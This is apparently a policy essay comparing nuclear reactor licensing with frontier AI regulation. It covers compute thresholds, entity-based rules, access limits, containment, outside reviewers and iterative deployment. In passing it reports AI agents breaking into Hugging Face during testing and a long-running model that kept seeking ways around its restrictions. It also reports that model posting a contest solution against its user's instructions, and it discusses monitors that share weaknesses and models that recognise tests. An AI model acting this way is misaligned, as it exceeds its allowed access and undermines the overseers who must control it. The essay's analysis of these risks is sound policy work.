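### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that they are imperfect. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute should be used as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer attention, not to decide which safeguards those models need. A developer can calculate the planned number of operations before training a model, but cannot test the model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Outsiders can also check a developer's claim about compute against the chips it used and how long it used them.

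A compute threshold can be a fairly crude filter if crossing it has only minor consequences. Reporting a harmless model wastes some staff time, but missing a dangerous one could be far more serious, which is a reason to set the threshold low. If crossing it meant a year's delay, mistakes in either direction would matter a great deal, and developers would have a strong incentive to stay just below it. Using compute as a first filter is therefore easier to justify for notice and testing requirements than for a ban on release.

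A compute threshold also needs a provision for risky models that fall below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that problem to future legislation.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from a legal research institute, warns that fixed numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. At least for now, it still prefers thresholds that combine compute with other measures to thresholds based on the developer alone.

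### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed the alternative of regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules would apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year, and would cover a company's security, internal use of AI and risk management as a whole. They would also apply to a small distilled model and to one the company never released, and nobody would have to decide which operations counted as training.

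The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

California and New York already combine the two approaches, but a company has to meet both thresholds before the strictest duties apply. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and avoid most of those duties, whereas a spending threshold would cover it. But a company's budget is no better a measure of danger than compute. A spending threshold would miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, and it could burden a large company whose models posed little risk.

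California is reviewing its own threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the agency accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favor keeping some measure of compute, though not necessarily 10^26. Any change would need a vote of the Legislature.

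## How far the comparison between reactors and AI models holds

Like reactor licensing, the new AI laws use size as a trigger, but they do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Several researchers have proposed adding that step, citing nuclear power as one example. Others think nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI.

### Supporters and critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this research concerns weapons, including arms races, treaties and international inspection. A newer group of studies looks at domestic safety rules and draws on the licensing of power plants. Wasil and colleagues, for example, recommend "affirmative safety", under which developers must demonstrate that certain risks stay below predetermined limits. Others treat the NRC as a possible blueprint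 for an AI regulator with its own technical experts and powers over development as well as release.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the "most direct parallel" to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It accepts that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading, because governments control the weapons centrally and AI lacks their clear physical limits. But it argues that comparing AI to civilian power plants avoids this problem.

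Two other papers describe what a licensing system might require. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the NRC and the American regulators of aircraft and drugs as models. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before starting development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says governments may soon require approval for the largest training runs, which they would identify by compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested an NRC for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

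AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI policy based on the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed", especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. A power reactor makes heat, but a single AI model can teach algebra, write software and help someone plan an attack, so a regulator cannot list every use the model must be safe for. Hatz collects further objections: software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about the risks.

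Some of these objections are stronger against weapons treaties than against reactor licensing. Private companies also built and owned the plants that the AEC licensed, and experts in the 1960s disagreed about the odds of a reactor accident by a factor of trillions. Hatz adds that even a failed analogy can be useful if it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

### Power and training compute

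A regulator can estimate a reactor's stock of iodine-131 from its thermal power, regardless of how skilled its designers were. No physical law links training compute to the harm a model can do. Models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities, and ability in one subject may be useless for causing harm in another.

The relation between compute and performance also changes over time. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a model trained with the amount of compute set by a fixed threshold will be stronger every year.

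| Years after setting the threshold | Iodine-131 in a 3,000 MWt reactor | Compute needed at the start to match a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 million curies | 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 80 million curies | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4 | 80 million curies | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 | 80 million curies | 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

Low power also limits the harm a reactor can do, because it cannot release more radioactive material than it holds, even if every safeguard fails. Low training compute does not reliably limit the harm an AI model can do, because the developer may have trained the model on a stronger one's answers or found a better method. Regulators could therefore exempt small reactors with some confidence, but they have less reason to exempt small models without testing any of them.

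Thermal power measures how fast a reactor produces heat, whereas training compute measures the computation used to make a model. The computation a company spends on running the model may be the closer counterpart to power. A model's training compute is the same whether one copy runs for an hour or 10,000 copies run for a month, but the 10,000 copies can do far more good or harm. A stored model also keeps its abilities indefinitely, while the iodine-131 in a reactor halves every eight days after shutdown.

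In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model because internal tests showed it had crossed the company's "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). By contrast, a utility would not discover halfway through construction that its reactor was ten times as powerful as planned. Despite the pause, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for wide release, and it is now on sale.

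The comparison holds best on builders' lack of experience with larger systems. The AEC limited new reactors to 3,800 MWt in 1973 partly because engineers had run so few large plants. A developer that trains a model with ten times its previous compute also goes beyond its experience, whether or not the new model proves dangerous. Officials can check for such an increase in advance, so compute is a reasonable trigger for closer review.

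### Distance and access

AI companies can limit who uses a model, much as the AEC limited how many people lived near a reactor. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI considers restricting a risky model to trusted users or releasing only tools that the model helped create.

If one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, limiting access to 1,000 randomly chosen users leaves about a 1 percent chance that one of them is an attacker. A million users would include about ten attackers. Vetting should lower the risk further.

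Restricting access to a model and siting a reactor far from people reduce different parts of the risk. Distance lowers the dose people receive in an accident, whatever caused it. Restricting access mostly lowers the chance that somebody misuses the model, and an attacker who does get in can still harm people in any country.

Limiting access to a model also sacrifices more benefits than building a reactor far from homes. A family 20 miles from a reactor gets the same electricity as one next door, and the only added cost is the power lines. But people without access to a model lose its help, and some of them may be doctors, or engineers trying to protect computer systems from attack.

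The comparison with siting no longer holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Regulators know where a reactor is and can order its owner to shut it down, but nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favor controls on AI chips modeled partly on controls on uranium, found no direct nuclear parallel to this problem.

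Publishing the weights also changes what a reviewer has to examine. OpenAI accepts that before publishing them, a developer should consider how a malicious user might modify the model, including by further training. The AEC had to review only the reactor that a utility planned to run, not other machines that someone else might build from the same parts.

### Harm before release

An unfinished reactor with no fuel cannot release fission products, so the AEC could leave its final safety judgment until the owner was ready to load the fuel.

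AI development has no building stage as harmless as a reactor's construction, because developers run a model many times while they train and test it. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent this. Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said it prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a review of one model at its release.

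Requiring approval before training would cover this stage, but reviewers would have little to examine because a planned model has no behavior to test. The ACRS had a similar difficulty with the Fermi reactor in 1956, when it could neither show that the design was dangerous nor find enough evidence that it was safe.

A better counterpart to loading fuel might be the first time a developer lets a partly trained model run programs or use a network. At that point reviewers would have a model to test, and the developer could still keep it on isolated computers. The reviewers might have to repeat the review several times during training, because the model's abilities would keep growing.

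### Containment and computer security

OpenAI borrows the idea of layered defenses partly from nuclear power and aviation. It trains models to refuse dangerous requests, monitors their use and protects its computers, so that several defenses would have to fail before anyone was harmed.

Layered safeguards are less useful if the layers can fail together, whether they are a reactor's emergency pumps or AI monitors. Several monitors built from the same model could easily share a weakness.

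Engineers can calculate the stress in a containment wall and measure its leaks before the reactor starts. Steam does not search for a way out of the building, but an AI model can do something close to that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, even though the whole sequence did not.

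In 1966, the ACRS realized that a large melted core might itself break the containment. A more capable model can likewise put more strain on the measures meant to contain it.

The AEC responded by concentrating on preventing a melt. Anthropic seems to rely on prevention in a similar way for the most worrying kind of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's safeguards would be "likely" to stop a catastrophe from misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to stop one if a model had a hidden tendency that affected its behavior everywhere. The company's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that such a tendency is very unlikely to exist.

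### Credible accidents and threat models

In 1962 the AEC judged reactor sites by one maximum credible accident and two dose limits. Anthropic's report instead covers several threats, including misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's threat modeling is sufficient.

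The second of these claims limits the analysis in the same way as the AEC's choice of a credible accident, because a threat that the analysts left out does not affect the result. Anthropic at least argues for the claim openly and lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models' abilities might change suddenly with scale, or the models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

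DiNunno and colleagues at the AEC described their assumed accident in curies, rem and miles, so critics could change one assumption and see how the result changed. A phrase such as "very unlikely" is harder to check. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000. If the first reader also thought the safeguards would fail 40 percent of the time and the second thought 20 percent, their estimates of the overall risk would be 2 percent and 0.02 percent, a hundredfold difference.

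Numbers alone would not solve this. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. In 1965, the AEC's contractor also produced precise odds of a reactor catastrophe, which the agency's staff judged useless.

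Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that the latest ones have no severe hidden misalignment. This evidence is useful if the new models closely resemble the old ones. Reactor manufacturers reasoned in much the same way when they scaled up from 200 MWe to 1,000 MWe, and they missed the change in what a melted core could do. OpenAI made the same point in 2025, when it called lessons from earlier AI models "useful but not definitive".

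### Low risk because of limited ability

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

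A small reactor can be safe for the same reason. At 1 MWt, the Fermi plant could not have caused a disaster in Detroit even if its containment had been useless. Its good record at that power was therefore no evidence that the containment would hold at 430 MWt.

Fermi's operators decided when to raise the reactor's power and could read its level from their instruments. AI developers have to infer a model's abilities from tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reactor operators and inspectors would rarely disagree about whether a reactor had passed its power limit.

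Limited ability may not protect people for long. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worried that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. His company has much at stake, and his forecast may be wrong. But if it is even roughly right, a review of July's models gives little assurance about those of the following summer.

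### Outside reviewers

METR's role resembles that of the ACRS in some ways. Both are groups of outside experts who can advise but cannot forbid. Both have also told those they advised that the evidence was too weak, which is different from finding a system dangerous. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The ACRS had made a similar judgment in its 1956 letter on the Fermi reactor.

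The ACRS advised a government agency that could refuse a permit. The commissioners approved Fermi anyway, but the unions could challenge their official decision in court and Congress could investigate it. When METR criticizes a developer's safety argument, that developer usually decides what happens next.

Reviewers' access has improved quickly. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. It did not use the veto or remove anything. For the November review, METR also saw extensive other private data. The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team has. The company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. In 1956, by contrast, the AEC did not let the governor of Michigan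 see its advisers' letter.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its researchers have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the strongest. By contrast, from 1957 the ACRS had to review every power reactor application, and a utility could not decline a review after an unfavorable one.

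Amodei compares evaluators who work inside a company to the supervisors that governments place in some banks. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because the NRC has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. But the NRC employs those inspectors, and the plant's owner cannot remove them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that federal law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

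A legal mandate does not guarantee independence either. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects to 2025 executive orders that gave a White House office oversight of the NRC's rules and required faster licensing. In the institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that governments are using the idea of an AI arms race to justify looser nuclear oversight. If they are right, demand for AI is helping to weaken the agency that some researchers want to use as a model for regulating AI.

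### Learning from use or proving safety first

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases AI systems in steps to learn about their risks from use. The company once expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI, and in 2019 it initially held back its GPT-2 model as a precaution. By 2025 it saw progress as a continuous series of systems and believed the best way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It also expected gradual release to give society time to adapt.

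OpenAI's long-running model is the best recent example of this argument. The company tested the model before letting staff use it, but the tests missed several kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the training and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

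OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Harvey Brooks of the ACRS argued in 1956 that some surprises would appear only in a complete, working reactor, and the loose plate at Fermi was later evidence for his view. Under prove-first release, a developer could release a system only after showing that it was acceptably safe. If such a rule required complete proof before any use, developers could not gather some of the evidence they needed.

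But OpenAI's example supports limited, monitored use much better than it supports wide public release. Even limited use had effects the company could not undo. Against its user's instructions, the model posted its solution to a public AI-training contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it and used the idea to set new records. That was harmless, but dangerous information could have spread in the same way.

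Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where the 2025 statement placed the burden of proof. He thought it subtly pushed the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer could rarely have such evidence about a new kind of failure. The AEC had at least required the owner to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, even when officials accepted little evidence for it.

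AI companies can gain experience far faster than reactor owners. By 1974 American commercial plants had run for only about 200 reactor-years, whereas a popular chatbot can have millions of conversations in a day. A trial of a million sessions without a serious failure would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, failure rates above about 3 in a million. But if users then started a billion sessions a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles later use, and attackers will look for situations that the trial missed.

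Learning from use works best when failures are small, noticeable and reversible. Most wrong answers from an AI model meet those conditions well enough. A theft of computer access or a leak of model weights may not, and help with a biological weapon would not. The AEC drew a similar distinction in practice when it let the Fermi reactor run at 1 MWt for more than two years before allowing higher power.

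Amodei's change of mind also doesn't clearly support either side. He thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He considers today's models an excellent source of evidence and wants another year or two to study them before AI becomes much more powerful. The AEC's staff had a similar purpose in 1965, when they proposed keeping large reactors out of cities for about ten years while operators gained experience elsewhere.

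Some companies have already slowed down a little. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay at Anthropic. But a company can reverse a voluntary delay, just as Anthropic in February dropped its promise to hold back inadequately protected models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

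### Did strict licensing stall nuclear power?

Opponents of prove-first release can point to nuclear power, which almost stopped growing in the United States after its safety rules became stricter. The stricter rules did raise costs and lengthen reviews.

But requiring licenses did not stop the industry. Manufacturers sold 31 reactors in 1967, when each one needed two approvals, ACRS reviews and a public hearing before construction. New orders ended in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the many rules that followed it cannot have caused the halt. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected after 1973, and high interest rates made any large plant expensive. Utilities also canceled coal plants.

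The boom of the 1960s is not clear evidence for prove-first rules either, because the AEC approved many of those plants while leaving hard questions for later, which made the plants more expensive. Nuclear history supports asking for evidence early more than it supports asking for little evidence.

Delay can also cause deaths. Coal plants supplied some of the electricity that canceled reactors would have produced, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. Amodei, who wants AI to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Regulators will wait too long if they count only the accidents that delay prevents and not the deaths it causes.

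AI companies also face competition that most utilities did not. A utility with a local monopoly lost money when its reactor was late, but it kept its customers. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a three-month delay lets a rival match a model with about 23 percent less compute. This puts a company that waits alone at a disadvantage, which is a reason to apply the same rule to every company. Those companies would still face competition from rivals in countries without the rule.

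Correcting a mistake may be cheaper for AI than it was for reactors. OpenAI could retrain and monitor its long-running model without any construction, so a developer that starts with restricted access can often add safeguards later. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that ability, which is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before publication than before a limited trial.
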